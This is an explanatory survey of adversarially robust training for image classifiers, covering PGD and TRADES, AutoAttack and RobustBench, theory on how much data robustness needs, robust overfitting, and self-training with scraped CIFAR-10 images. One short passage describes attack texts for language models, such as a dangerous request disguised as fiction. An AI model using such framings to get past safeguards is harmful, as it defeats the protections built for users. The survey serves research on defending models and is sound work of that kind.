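# The data that adversarially robust training needs, and what it costs to obtain

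## What robust training is and which data it uses

Adversarially robust training is a group of methods for training a machine-learning model to keep giving correct answers when somebody deliberately alters its inputs to make it fail. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, which assign a picture to one of a fixed list of classes, but the same problem arises in medical imaging, malware detection and language models. These attacks, called evasion attacks, happen when the trained model is in use, whereas poisoning attacks tamper with the training data. *It Is All About Data* (Xiong, Tegegn and colleagues, 2023) reviews 77 papers on how training data affects robustness and concludes that a model needs more examples to be accurate and robust than to be accurate alone, which researchers have proved for some simple cases. The cost of those extra examples depends on the method and the kind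 of data it uses.

### One altered image

The standard illustration comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy's *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). They took a photograph of a panda that GoogLeNet, an image classifier, recognised correctly, and shifted every pixel value up or down by 0.007, about the smallest step an ordinary 8-bit image file can record. GoogLeNet classified the altered photograph as a gibbon, according to the survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017). A person sees no difference between the two images.

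The direction of each shift matters far more than its size. The simplest classifier multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the products to get a score. If every pixel value moves by ε in whichever direction raises the score, the score rises by ε·m·n, where m is the average absolute weight and n is the number of pixel values. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values. With m = 0.01 and ε = 8/255, each value adds about 0.0003 on average and the whole picture adds 0.96, which can easily be enough to change the classifier's decision. Shifts in random directions mostly cancel out, so Goodfellow and colleagues considered random noise a very inefficient substitute for real attacks in training.

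*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) formally defines an adversarial example. If a classifier assigns an input x to its correct class c, an adversarial example is any valid input z within a distance ε of x that the classifier assigns to a different class. The number ε is the perturbation budget, the largest change the attacker may make, and its meaning depends on how distance is measured. The usual choice for images is the ℓ∞ distance, the largest change in any single pixel value, so ε = 8/255 lets every value move by up to eight of the 255 brightness steps. The ℓ2 distance is the straight-line distance between the two images, so a bound on it limits the combined size of all the changes.

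Researchers pick budgets small enough that the correct label should stay the same. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) points out that resisting changes within these budgets is necessary for robustness but not sufficient, because an attacker could also rotate the picture or change its colours. The budget needs a different definition outside images. For example, an attacker may change as much of a malicious program as they like, provided that it still does its damage.

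### Clean, robust and certified accuracy

Much of the research on robust training uses CIFAR-10, a small collection of images. It has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images of 32 by 32 pixels, divided equally among ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. Its small size means that experiments need relatively little compute, which matters because robust training is slow.

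Suppose a classifier gets 90 out of 100 test images right, so its clean accuracy is 90%. An attack with a fixed budget then finds adversarial examples for 35 of those 90 images, so the robust accuracy under that attack is 55%. A mathematical proof shows that no change within the budget can alter the classifier's correct answer on 40 of the images, so the certified accuracy is 40%. The other 15 images that withstood the attack are undecided, because a better attack might succeed on them or a better proof might show that they are safe.

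The gap between 40% and 55% is hard to close. Computing the exact share of images that a network classifies correctly under every allowed change is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, according to Croce and colleagues, so no known method stays fast as the problem grows. Attacks therefore give an upper bound on true robustness, and proofs give an often very cautious lower bound. A robust accuracy is of little use unless the attack and the budget are reported with it.

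### The min-max objective

Ordinary training searches for the weights of the network, written θ, that make the average loss small. The loss L(θ, x, y) is a number that grows as the network's output for the input x departs from the correct label y. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave adversarial training its usual mathematical form by putting an attacker inside that average:

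min over θ of E [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here S is the set of changes that the budget allows, δ is a change in S, and E is the average over inputs and their labels. The inner maximum is the attack, which searches for the allowed change that most increases the current network's loss. Training then searches for weights that keep the loss low even under the worst allowed change, which is the outer minimum. If the whole expression is close to zero, no attack within the budget can succeed.

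Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so Mądry and colleagues approximate it with projected gradient descent, or PGD, which improves the altered image a little at a time. One step is

xₜ₊₁ = Π ( xₜ + α · sign( ∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y) ) )

The gradient ∇ₓ L shows how the loss would change if each pixel value rose slightly on its own. The step uses only the sign of each entry and moves every pixel by a fixed amount α in the direction that raises the loss. The projection Π then moves any pixel outside the budget back to the nearest allowed value.

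For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues start at a random point within a budget of 8, on the scale where pixel values run from 0 to 255, and take seven steps of size 2. A pixel with the value 120 can therefore end up anywhere from 112 to 128. If the random start puts it at 117 and the gradient is positive throughout, the first five steps move it to 119, 121, 123, 125 and 127. The sixth step would take it to 129, so the projection returns it to 128, and the seventh step leaves it there. All 3,072 values in the image move this way at once.

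The attack on the panda used the one-step version, called the fast gradient sign method, with α equal to the whole budget. Mądry and colleagues prefer several steps because a network can overfit to the narrow range of alterations that a single step produces.

After the attack, training continues as usual, but with the altered images in place of the originals and the labels unchanged. For smooth functions, Danskin's theorem guarantees that an update computed at the worst-case input also lowers the worst-case loss. Neural networks do not quite meet the theorem's conditions, and PGD finds the worst case only approximately, so the justification in practice is experimental. The attack starts from scratch each time the same image comes up, because the weights have changed and the old alteration may no longer fool the network.

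### TRADES and a penalty without labels

Another way to use the altered copies is to penalise the network for changing its output. The best-known method is TRADES, from *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019). The paper starts by dividing robust error into the share of inputs that the classifier gets wrong without any attack, and the share that it gets right but that lie within ε of its decision boundary, where an allowed change can push them across. In the example of 100 images, these parts are the 10 ordinary mistakes and the 35 or more images that an attack can break.

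TRADES gives each part its own term in the loss:

L(f(x), y) + β · max over x′ of KL( f(x′) ‖ f(x) )

The function f gives the network's probability for each class, and x′ ranges over all inputs within the budget around x. The ordinary loss on the unaltered input reduces mistakes, while the penalty pushes the boundary away from the training images. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far two sets of probabilities differ and is zero when they agree. Zhang and colleagues write the weight as 1/λ and allow other measures in the penalty; the form with β and KL appears in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020). A larger β increases robustness but somewhat lowers clean accuracy.

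The label y occurs only in the ordinary loss. Suppose a two-class network gives an image a probability of 0.9 for "cat" and 0.1 for "dog", and the attack changes these to 0.6 and 0.4. The divergence is 0.6·ln(0.6/0.9) + 0.4·ln(0.4/0.1), or about 0.31. The ordinary loss is −ln 0.9, about 0.11, if the image shows a cat, and −ln 0.1, about 2.30, if it shows a dog. The penalty is 0.31 in both cases, so computing it doesn't require the label.

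The search for x′ needs no label either, because it maximises the same divergence. (It has to start slightly away from x, where the divergence and its gradient are both zero.) Zhang and colleagues noted that unlabelled images could therefore help estimate the penalty. The min-max objective, by contrast, uses the label in both the attack and the loss.

Training still needs labels, because a network that answered "cat" with the same probability for every picture would have a penalty of zero but be useless. The ordinary loss uses labels to tie the network's outputs to the right classes. For images without labels, *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* uses pseudo-labels, which come from an ordinarily trained model rather than a person.

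### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Researchers who test their own defence with a weak attack will overestimate its robustness. Plain PGD can be weak because its fixed step size may not suit every network and its usual loss can fail on a very confident one. If the network gives the correct class a probability so close to 1 that the computer rounds the gradient to zero, PGD has no direction to follow. Multiplying all of a network's class scores by a large constant is enough to cause this, even though it changes none of the network's decisions and so removes no adversarial examples.

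Croce and Hein built AutoAttack to avoid such failures without manual tuning. It runs four attacks in sequence, each only on the images the earlier ones failed to break. The first is Auto-PGD, a version of PGD that starts with large steps, halves them when progress stalls and resumes from the best point found so far. The second is Auto-PGD with a different loss, which divides the correct class's lead over a rival by a gap between other scores, so that scaling all the scores doesn't change the loss. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest change that alters the network's answer. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients and instead queries the network up to 5,000 times per image. Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as a minimum test for any new defence and did not claim that it was the strongest possible attack.

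RobustBench is a public leaderboard that applies AutoAttack to models from many research groups under fixed perturbation budgets. For CIFAR-10, these are 8/255 in ℓ∞ distance and 0.5 in ℓ2 distance. The leaderboard excludes classifiers that have zero gradients, give partly random answers, or solve a new optimisation problem for each input, because such designs often defeat the standard attacks without being much more robust. If another attack reduces a model's accuracy further than AutoAttack does, the leaderboard also shows that lower accuracy. *VanillaBench* (2026) calls RobustBench the most widely used standardised benchmark in the field, but objects that it lists only robust models, so readers cannot see how much lower a model's clean accuracy is than an ordinary model's.

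The leaderboard also has a column for extra data, which Croce and colleagues included because additional training images give a model a clear advantage. RobustBench marks a model trained on 300 million additional synthetic images as using no extra data. The label can therefore mean that a model used no extra collected images, however many generated ones it used.

### Four things called data

Papers on robust training use the word "data" for four things with very different costs, and that column is one example of this confusion.

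Original inputs are the photographs, scans, programs or texts that exist before any attack. Somebody has to collect them or, for synthetic images, generate them. CIFAR-10 is a subset of 80 Million Tiny Images, a much larger collection that came from web searches.

Labels are the correct answers. Each label in the CIFAR-10 files takes up only one byte, beside 3,072 bytes of pixels, but the labels required human work. The search term used to find an image served as its rough label. Students paid by the hour removed images that did not fit, including line drawings and pictures with several prominent objects. The researchers then checked every label themselves.

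Altered copies are the x + δ of the min-max objective and the x′ of TRADES. Nobody has to collect or label them, because each copy takes the label of the original image. Goodfellow and colleagues describe this as a heuristic labeller that "copies labels from nearby points". On CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues train for 100 passes through the 50,000 images, producing five million altered copies. Making these copies requires no additional photographs, but it takes computing time. They estimate that this typically makes adversarial training more than ten times slower than ordinary training.

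Attack texts are prompts or other passages meant to make a language model, or the filters around it, fail, such as a request for dangerous instructions presented as fiction. The method used for images does not transfer directly to text. A picture of a cat still shows a cat after a pixel changes by two brightness steps, but words have no comparable scale, and no number like 8/255 defines which rewordings keep a request's meaning. Many attack texts are not altered versions of a harmless original, so people or models have to write them, or somebody has to find them in records of real use.

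Developers face four obstacles in obtaining this material: curation, privacy, ownership and labour. Curation means deciding which inputs belong in the training set and removing those that are wrong, duplicated or irrelevant. Privacy matters wherever inputs reveal something about people, most obviously in medical scans but also in scraped photographs. According to the UCI Machine Learning Repository's entry for CIFAR-10, images from the web may contain sensitive information, which is why the larger tiny-images collection was retracted. Ownership determines whether someone who holds a file may share it, a serious difficulty when the inputs are commercial programs. Labour is the time people spend labelling inputs or writing attacks. Altered copies largely avoid all four obstacles, but an attack can compute them only from an original that somebody has already obtained.

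## A two-class problem in which the extra data can be calculated

Nobody can calculate how many photographs a robust image classifier needs, because nobody can write down the probability distribution that photographs come from. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) avoids this difficulty by using an artificial two-class problem with a known distribution. In this problem, a single labelled example can give an ordinary error of 1%, but the number needed for robustness grows roughly with the square root of the number of features, whatever the training method.

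### One example for accuracy, many for robustness

Each input is a list of d numbers, called features, which stand in for pixel values. The two classes are +1 and −1, and their average inputs are θ and −θ. Each example has a randomly chosen class y, and its input is yθ plus independent, normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ in every feature. Schmidt and colleagues fix the length of θ at √d, so its entries have a typical size of 1. They let σ grow to a small multiple of d^¼, so with enough features, the noise in each one can be much larger than the difference between the class averages in that feature.

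The learner multiplies one labelled example by its label and uses the result as the weights of a linear classifier, which answers +1 if the weighted sum of the features is positive. This sum is reliable even though no single feature is. The class means contribute about d to it in the right direction, while the main noise term has a typical size of σ²√d, which is a small fraction of d if σ is a small multiple of d^¼.

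As with pixels, shifting every feature by ε against the sign of its weight lowers the score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. After training on a single example, the weights are mostly noise of size σ, so the attack removes about 0.8·ε·σ·d from a score of about d and usually succeeds once ε·σ exceeds about 1.25. The noise in the weights mostly cancels out on ordinary inputs, but the attacker knows the sign of every weight and can make all the errors add up.

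More examples help because averaging n of them reduces the noise in the weights to σ/√n. The attack then removes roughly ε·σ·d/√n. This is less than d once n exceeds ε²σ², which is proportional to ε²√d when σ is proportional to d^¼. Schmidt and colleagues prove that, for ε up to 1/4, a constant times ε²√d examples gives a robust error of at most 1%, and that one example is still enough if ε is below d^(−¼)/4.

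### Why a better algorithm would not help much

Schmidt and colleagues prove that no method can need far less data than averaging does. Their lower bound covers every possible way of turning n examples into a classifier, however much computing it uses. If σ is proportional to d^¼ and n is at most a constant times ε²√d / ln d, the expected robust error is at least ½(1 − 1/d). At best, this is only slightly lower than the robust error of ½ for a classifier that ignores its input and always answers +1. The upper bound from averaging and this lower bound differ only by constants and the factor ln d.

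The proof treats θ as unknown and draws each of its entries from a standard normal distribution. After n examples, the best estimate of θ is

m = n/(σ² + n) · (average of the examples, each multiplied by its label)

Given what the learner has seen, a new input of class +1 follows a normal distribution centred on m, and one of class −1 follows a distribution of the same shape centred on −m. The attacker subtracts m from every positive input and adds m to every negative one. Both distributions are then identical and centred on zero, so any classifier gets half of these inputs wrong on average.

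This attack is within the budget only if no entry of m is larger than ε. With few examples, the factor n/(σ² + n) keeps m close to zero, and its entries have a typical size of √(n/(σ² + n)). The largest of the d entries is about √(2 ln d) times as big, which produces the logarithm in the bound. All the entries can be below ε, yet large enough in combination over d features to separate the two classes. The same few examples can therefore give an accurate classifier and still leave every classifier open to attack.

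The attacker needs only the training examples to find m. The same shift works on all inputs of a class and against every classifier trained on those examples. Schmidt and colleagues liken this to a known problem with neural networks, where an adversarial example made for one network often fools another.

The bound assumes that the learner knows nothing about θ in advance. An algorithm that starts with good information about the class means could need far fewer examples. Schmidt and colleagues note that the design of image networks already includes some prior information about images, and suggest that adding more could make robust training easier.

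### Replacing labels with guesses

The lower bound counts labelled examples, but most of the labels turn out to be unnecessary. Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, study the same model with the noise rescaled to σ² = √(n₀d). Here n₀ is the number of labelled examples that gives a useful ordinary accuracy, with an error of at most 1/3. They train a classifier in two steps, a procedure called self-training:

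1. Average n₀ labelled examples to get a first classifier, and use it to give every unlabelled input a pseudo-label.
2. Multiply each unlabelled input by its pseudo-label and average the results to get the final classifier.

Even if a third of the pseudo-labels are wrong, each wrong one only cancels the contribution of a right one. The average is then about a third of the class mean, plus noise that shrinks towards zero as the number of inputs grows. A linear classifier depends only on the direction of its weights, so the shortened mean works as well as the full one.

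For a robust error of at most 0.1%, Carmon and colleagues' guarantee requires 4·n₀·ε²√(d/n₀) examples if all are labelled. With self-training, it requires n₀ labelled examples and 288·n₀·ε²√(d/n₀) unlabelled ones, or 72 times as many inputs. Much of that factor arises because the proof cautiously allows for only a sixth of the mean surviving. In this model, robustness needs many more inputs than ordinary accuracy but no more labels. Carmon and colleagues then tested the idea on CIFAR-10 with half a million scraped images.

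Self-training needs many more unlabelled inputs when some of them are irrelevant. Suppose only a fraction α of the inputs belong to either class and the rest are noise. The class mean in the final average is then multiplied by α, while the noise stays the same. Because the noise falls only with the square root of the number of inputs, the total needed grows by 1/α². If half of the inputs are relevant, self-training needs four times as many in total, and twice as many relevant ones. If a tenth are relevant, it needs a hundred times as many in total. Carmon and colleagues prove that this growth is unavoidable for their self-training procedure, but not for every procedure. Removing the irrelevant inputs beforehand would avoid the increase, so the value of curation can be measured in this model.

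### A trillion features and a CIFAR-10 image

Suppose d is a trillion, n₀ is 100 and ε is 1/4. Then √(d/n₀) is 100,000 and ε² is 1/16, so ε²√(d/n₀) is 6,250. The natural logarithm of d is about 27.6. The table compares this case with d = 3,072, the number of values in a CIFAR-10 image.

| | Formula | d = 10¹² | d = 3,072 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled examples for useful ordinary accuracy | n₀ | 100 | 100 |
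| Labelled examples that provably do not give robustness | n₀·ε²√(d/n₀) / (8 ln d) | 2,827 | 0.54 |
| Labelled examples that give a robust error of at most 0.1% | 4·n₀·ε²√(d/n₀) | 2.5 million | formula does not apply |
| Unlabelled inputs that do the same, with 100 labelled examples | 288·n₀·ε²√(d/n₀) | 180 million | formula does not apply |

The last two formulas hold only if ε²√(d/n₀) is larger than some constant, and Carmon and colleagues do not give its value. Their expressions for the error of the averaging classifier provide a check. For n labelled examples and large d, they come to

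ordinary error ≈ Q(A), robust error ≤ Q(A − ε(d/n₀)^¼), with A ≈ 1/√(√(n₀/d) + n₀/n)

Q(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds t. With a trillion features and 2.5 million examples, A is about 141 and the attack subtracts 79. The robust error is therefore about Q(62), which is practically zero and well within the guarantee. About 730,000 examples would be enough for a robust error of 0.1%.

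With 2,827 examples, the same classifier misclassifies only about one ordinary input in twenty million. Yet under attack, every classifier trained on those examples fails, on average, on half of its inputs. The attack from the proof stays well within the limit of 0.25 per feature. The entries of m have a typical size of 0.017, and the largest of the trillion is about 0.12.

For d = 3,072, by contrast, the lower bound is 0.54 examples, which rules out nothing because any training set has at least one. The value of ε²√(d/n₀) is only 0.35, and the formula in the third row would give 139 examples, for which the lowest robust error that the error expression guarantees is 32%. If all the entries of the class mean have the same size, even a classifier built from the exact mean has a robust error of about 4%, so no amount of data could reduce the error to 0.1%.

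Extra data still helps at this size, but much less is needed. With 100 examples, the averaging classifier has an ordinary error of about 18%. About 390 examples are enough to bring its error under attack down to the same level, so robustness takes at most four times as much data, rather than several thousand times as much.

The theorem therefore describes how the need for data grows with the number of features, but it cannot be used to estimate how many images CIFAR-10 lacks. With these values of n₀ and ε, the lower bound exceeds the 100 examples used in ordinary learning only above roughly 700 million features, the size of a colour picture of about 15,000 by 15,000 pixels. The budget of 1/4 is relative to class means with entries of about 1, so it is not comparable with 8/255 of the brightness range. Real pixels also do not vary independently of one another.

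### Smaller training sets of real images

Schmidt and colleagues ran experiments on MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10 to find out whether real images behave in a similar way. MNIST contains handwritten digits in almost pure black and white, and SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, with more than 600,000 for training.

The first experiments used adversarial training on full training sets. On MNIST, the network reached a robust accuracy of around 90%, with little difference between training and test images. On CIFAR-10, it withstood the attack on almost all of the training images but on only 47% of the test images, which was the best published result at the time. Its clean accuracy on the test images was about 87%, so it was mainly the robustness that failed to generalise.

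They then trained networks on random, class-balanced subsets of each collection, with each larger subset containing the smaller ones. For each size they tried several training budgets and reported the best result against a 20-step PGD attack. On all three collections, reaching a given robust accuracy took significantly more images than reaching the same clean accuracy. The difference was clearest on SVHN, where clean accuracy stopped improving well before robust accuracy did.

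These experiments support the theory's general prediction, but they do not test the square-root formula, because the number of features in each collection stayed fixed. They also do not prove that more images would close the gap on CIFAR-10. A network that fits its training set almost perfectly but fails on new images may lack data, or its training method may be at fault. Finding out which would require training on more than the 50,000 images in the training set.

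### When robustness needs little extra data

Knowing something about the inputs can remove the need for extra examples. Schmidt and colleagues show this with a model in which every feature is either +1 or −1. The two classes have opposite patterns of signs, and each feature of an example matches its class's pattern with probability ½ + τ. If τ is at least a constant times d^(−¼), one example is again enough for an ordinary error of 1%.

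Linear classifiers have the same difficulty as before. For budgets of about τ, they need on the order of √d examples, up to a logarithmic factor, and for budgets above 3τ no linear classifier has a robust error below 1/6, even with unlimited data. But a classifier can first round every feature to +1 or −1. If the attacker lowers a feature from 1 to 0.1, rounding turns it back into 1. This undoes every attack with a budget below 1, so the classifier learned from one example is now robust.

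The same idea worked on MNIST, where most pixels are close to black or white. Schmidt and colleagues replaced the network's first layer with fixed filters that suppress small brightness changes, and the network then needed significantly fewer images to become robust. The original network could have learned such filters, so the change only saved it from having to learn them from data. On CIFAR-10, where pixel values cover the whole range, the filters made no significant difference. Success on MNIST is therefore weak evidence that a method will need little data on other datasets.

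The distance between the classes also matters. In the Gaussian model the two classes overlap, so even the best classifier makes some mistakes, and an attack causes more. Bhattacharjee, Jha and Chaudhuri (2020), in *Sample Complexity of Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data*, argue that many real tasks have well-separated classes. They study data for which some linear classifier makes no errors, even when an attacker can move every input by a distance r.

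Robustness can still require much more data if this separation is only just wide enough. For any learning method and any n, Bhattacharjee and colleagues construct a distribution on which the expected robust error is at least a constant times d/n. On the same data, a standard method that places the boundary as far as possible from both classes has an ordinary error of at most a constant times 1/n. Many boundaries separate the classes accurately, but only one leaves a distance of r on both sides. Finding it requires inputs near the edges of the classes, and the number required grows with d. The gap between robust and ordinary error is therefore at least proportional to d, compared with √d in the Gaussian model.

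The dependence on d disappears if the classes remain separated by an extra margin γ after the attacker has moved every input. The robust error is then at most a constant times Δ²/(γ²n), where Δ is the diameter of the data. Bhattacharjee and colleagues achieve this bound with a simple form of adversarial training. For each example, the algorithm computes the worst allowed alteration and, if the current classifier misclassifies the altered copy, adds that copy, multiplied by its label, to the weights.

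This result weakens the claim that robust training always needs far more data in high dimensions. It concerns classes that a linear boundary can separate, and image classes usually need a much more complicated boundary, so it is unclear how far the result applies to photographs. The bound also becomes useless as γ approaches zero, so a task can need little extra data at one perturbation budget and a great deal at a slightly larger one.

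### When more data lowers clean accuracy

More examples can also make an adversarially trained model worse on unaltered inputs. *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (Min, Chen and Karbasi, 2020) studies the Gaussian model with a limit on the size of each weight and a linear loss, which falls steadily as the score for the correct class rises. More data always lowers the loss on unaltered inputs if ε is small compared with the class mean, but if ε is larger than every entry of the mean, that loss eventually rises with each further example.

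For example, suppose that one feature has a class mean of 1 and noise with a standard deviation of 2, and that ε is 1.2. Training gives the feature a weight of the correct sign only if its average over the examples, each multiplied by its label, exceeds 1.2. With one example, the probability of this is 46%. With 400 examples, the average is almost always close to 1, and the probability falls to about 2%. With more data, training therefore usually stops using the feature because the attacker can reverse it, although it would still help on unaltered inputs.

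Min and colleagues also report an intermediate case, with ε slightly below the mean, in which the loss falls, rises and falls again. Their proof of this case is doubtful because it gives the feature a weight of the wrong sign whenever the average lies between zero and ε, although a weight of zero has a lower worst-case loss. With that correction, the intermediate case disappears under the linear loss, but the rise for large ε remains. In their simulations with ordinary classification error, however, the error rises and then falls when the mean is 1 and ε is between 0.7 and 1.0.

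Min and colleagues measured the loss on unaltered inputs, so their results don't show that more data reduces robustness. Their clearest result also requires an attacker strong enough to erase the difference between the classes, and researchers choose attack budgets for images to avoid that. But the effect also occurs at smaller budgets. In a simulation with a support vector machine, a standard type of linear classifier, and class means of 1 in both features, more data raised the loss on unaltered inputs at ε = 0.7.

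## CIFAR-10 with half a million scraped images

Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) showed in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* that training past a certain point widens the gap between robustness on the training images and robustness on new ones.

### Robust overfitting

Rice and colleagues repeated Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment with ε = 8/255 and measured robustness throughout 200 passes over the training set. After 100 passes they divided the learning rate, which sets the size of each change to the weights, by ten. Robust accuracy on the test images soon jumped to 56.8%, then fell to 48.6% by the end, even though the robust loss on the training images kept falling. Clean accuracy rose slightly over the same period, from 86.1% to 86.6%. The decline in robust test accuracy is called robust overfitting. It surprised researchers because ordinary networks usually improve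 or hold steady when they train for longer.

Robust accuracy also fell on other datasets, from 61.0% to 54.4% on SVHN and from 28.1% to 21.4% on CIFAR-100, which is similar to CIFAR-10 but has a hundred classes. On ImageNet, with ε = 4/255, it fell from 37.3% to an average of 14.5%, though the results fluctuated widely. ImageNet has more than a million training images, so a large dataset does not by itself prevent robust overfitting. But those images are divided among a thousand classes, which leaves fewer per class than in CIFAR-10.

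The simplest remedy is early stopping, which means keeping the version of the network that did best on images held out from training. Rice and colleagues set aside 1,000 training images for this and reached a robust accuracy of 53.1% with a smaller network, almost the same as its best test result of 53.3%. Early stopping also changed the ranking of methods. Plain adversarial training, stopped at its best point, reached 57.7% under the attack that Zhang and colleagues had used to report 56.6% for TRADES. Measuring how much extra images help therefore requires a baseline that was also stopped at its best point. *Label Noise in Adversarial Training* (2021) points out that robust and clean accuracy often peak at different times, in which case no single stopping point is best for both.

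The cause of robust overfitting is less clear. *Label Noise in Adversarial Training* attributes it to errors in the labels of the altered copies and proposes relabelling them, which would require no new photographs. However, there is also good evidence that 50,000 images are too few. Carmon and colleagues saw robust accuracy decline late in training when they used CIFAR-10 alone, but not when they added half a million scraped images.

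Rice and colleagues compared those images with remedies that need no extra data, including penalties on large weights, covering part of each picture (cutout) and blending pairs of pictures (mixup). None of these remedies worked better than early stopping alone. Adding the scraped images and stopping early raised the best robust accuracy from 53.3% to 59.8%. Part of that gain may be luck, because 59.8% is the best test result from a run whose accuracy fluctuated by several points.

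### Selecting the images

The method that Carmon and colleagues used is called robust self-training. It applies the self-training procedure from the two-class problem to neural networks:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on the 50,000 labelled CIFAR-10 images.
2. Select 500,000 more images from 80 Million Tiny Images.
3. Use the ordinary classifier to give each selected image a pseudo-label.
4. Train a new network on all 550,000 images with a robust loss.

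The second step was the hardest, because most of the 79.3 million images show nothing from the ten CIFAR-10 classes and their search words don't reliably describe their content. Carmon and colleagues therefore trained a classifier with eleven classes, the ten from CIFAR-10 and one for everything else. For the eleventh class, they used a million random images whose search words do not occur in CIFAR-10. The classifier distinguished CIFAR-10 images from the rest with 93.8% accuracy. For each of the ten classes, they took the 50,000 images it assigned to that class with the most confidence.

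Carmon and colleagues estimate that 90–95% of the selected images are relevant, though many of those selected as frogs or deer show something else. They could probably have improved the selection with more tuning, but chose not to, partly because anyone using the method elsewhere would also have some irrelevant images.

CIFAR-10 comes from the same collection, so copies of its test images could easily have ended up in the training set. To prevent this, Carmon and colleagues removed every image within an ℓ2 distance of 2,000 from any test image, measured on pixel values from 0 to 255. Two images are this far apart if all of their 3,072 values differ by about 36. The rule removed 13.5 million images, 17% of the candidates, and left 65.8 million. There are only 10,000 test images, so most of the removed images can hardly have been copies, and the rule was probably stricter than necessary. The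 test images did slightly influence the selection, because Carmon and colleagues used them to choose which version of the eleven-class classifier to keep.

In *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?*, Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues (2019) show how much such overlap matters. They independently developed a very similar method using images from the same collection, and at first removed only exact duplicates of test images. When they also removed near-duplicates, about a million images in all, their robust accuracies fell by roughly 0.5 to 2 points.

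### What the images added

The ordinary classifier that supplied the pseudo-labels had a clean accuracy of 96.0%. Carmon and colleagues trained the final network with the TRADES loss, using the pseudo-labels for the scraped images. Half of each batch of 256 images came from CIFAR-10 and half from the scraped images, so each scraped image counted a tenth as much as an original. Training produced about ten million altered copies, twice as many as Zhang and colleagues produced in 100 passes through CIFAR-10, and took 28 hours on four graphics processors.

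The final network had a robust accuracy of 62.5% at ε = 8/255, compared with 55.4% for the published TRADES model under the same attack. Its clean accuracy was also higher, at 89.7% compared with 84.9%. These were among the best results of 2019. The published TRADES model used a slightly larger network, so Carmon and colleagues also trained their own network with TRADES on CIFAR-10 alone, stopping the training early. Its robust accuracy was 54.1%, which suggests that the extra images added about eight points.

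The images did not improve robustness without a robust loss. When Carmon and colleagues trained a network on the same images and pseudo-labels with a standard loss, it reached 96.4% clean accuracy but 0% robust accuracy.

Stronger attacks can make such gains look smaller. Uesato and colleagues used a 20-step attack and another, called MultiTargeted, that needs much more computation. MultiTargeted tries to push each image into every wrong class separately, with 200 steps and 20 random starts per class. The table shows their results for 34-layer networks.

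| Scraped images added to CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, 20-step attack | Robust accuracy, MultiTargeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (TRADES) | 84.9% | 57.1% | 52.6% |
| 100,000 | 86.0% | 59.4% | 52.6% |
| 200,000 | 85.9% | 62.2% | 53.4% |
| 500,000 | 78.3% | 58.0% | 49.0% |

With 200,000 extra images, the gain over TRADES was five points under the weaker attack but less than one under MultiTargeted. A 106-layer network trained with the same images reached 56.3% under MultiTargeted, so most of the improvement under that attack came only with the deeper network. Uesato and colleagues did not report how a network of that depth performs without the extra images, so the effect of depth cannot be separated from the effect of the images.

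Certified accuracy avoids this difficulty because no later attack can lower it. Carmon and colleagues also trained networks to make stable predictions under random noise. The resulting classifier adds noise to an image many times and returns the network's most frequent prediction, and a theorem gives a distance within which no change to the image can alter that prediction. Each guarantee has a small chance of being wrong because it relies on a finite number of noisy copies. The scraped images raised certified accuracy from 58.6% to 63.8% at a budget of 2/255. This is the firmest evidence that the images improved robustness, though the budget is only a quarter of the usual one.

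### How good the labels have to be

Carmon and colleagues compared pseudo-labels with true labels on SVHN, which has a core training set of 73,000 images and another 531,000 easier ones, all labelled. At ε = 4/255, training on the core set alone gave a robust accuracy of 75.3%. Adding the easier images raised it to 86.0% with pseudo-labels and 86.4% with true labels. True labels added at most one percentage point over pseudo-labels in any of the SVHN comparisons. This was an easy test, however, because only 1.6% of the pseudo-labels were wrong.

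Uesato and colleagues made the test harder by keeping only 4,000 CIFAR-10 labels. A network trained on those 4,000 images had a robust accuracy of 32.5% under the 20-step attack. Adding 32,000 unlabelled CIFAR-10 images raised this to 54.1%, compared with 55.5% when all 36,000 images were labelled. The unlabelled images therefore provided about 94% of the gain from labelled ones. Uesato and colleagues report 97.6%, but that appears to be the ratio of the two final accuracies. Reducing the number of labels further had a larger effect, lowering robust accuracy to 51.9% with 2,000 labels and 47.7% with 1,000.

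They also deliberately made the pseudo-labels worse by training the ordinary classifier on fewer and fewer images. Robust accuracy hardly changed as the share of wrong pseudo-labels rose from 7% to 23%. Even with 48% of them wrong, the network's robust accuracy was 6.3 points higher than that of the best network trained without the unlabelled images. In ordinary training with the same pseudo-labels, however, clean accuracy fell by almost one point for every extra point of pseudo-label error.

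Uesato and colleagues explain this by dividing the loss into two parts, much as TRADES does. A network can learn roughly which class is which from a few thousand labels. It needs more images to learn to keep its predictions stable when images it has not seen are changed slightly, and an image with the wrong label can still help with that.

Pseudo-labels improve robust accuracy, even though the TRADES penalty can be computed without them. When Carmon and colleagues used the same half million images without pseudo-labels, robust accuracy reached only 56.5%, compared with 62.5% with them. In some of Uesato and colleagues' experiments, the network learned to give every class the same probability on the unlabelled images, and its accuracy on the test images was close to random guessing. Pseudo-labels prevent this by fixing the target answers in advance, even if many of them are wrong.

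### More images and less relevant ones

Carmon and colleagues found that 100,000 of their scraped images gave about half the gain of all 500,000. With only 40,000, the network did slightly worse than the published TRADES model, probably because they had not adjusted the training settings for so few. They suspected that the benefit levelled off at around half a million images for their network and computing budget, but they had not tuned training at each size and did not trust the trend enough to extrapolate from it.

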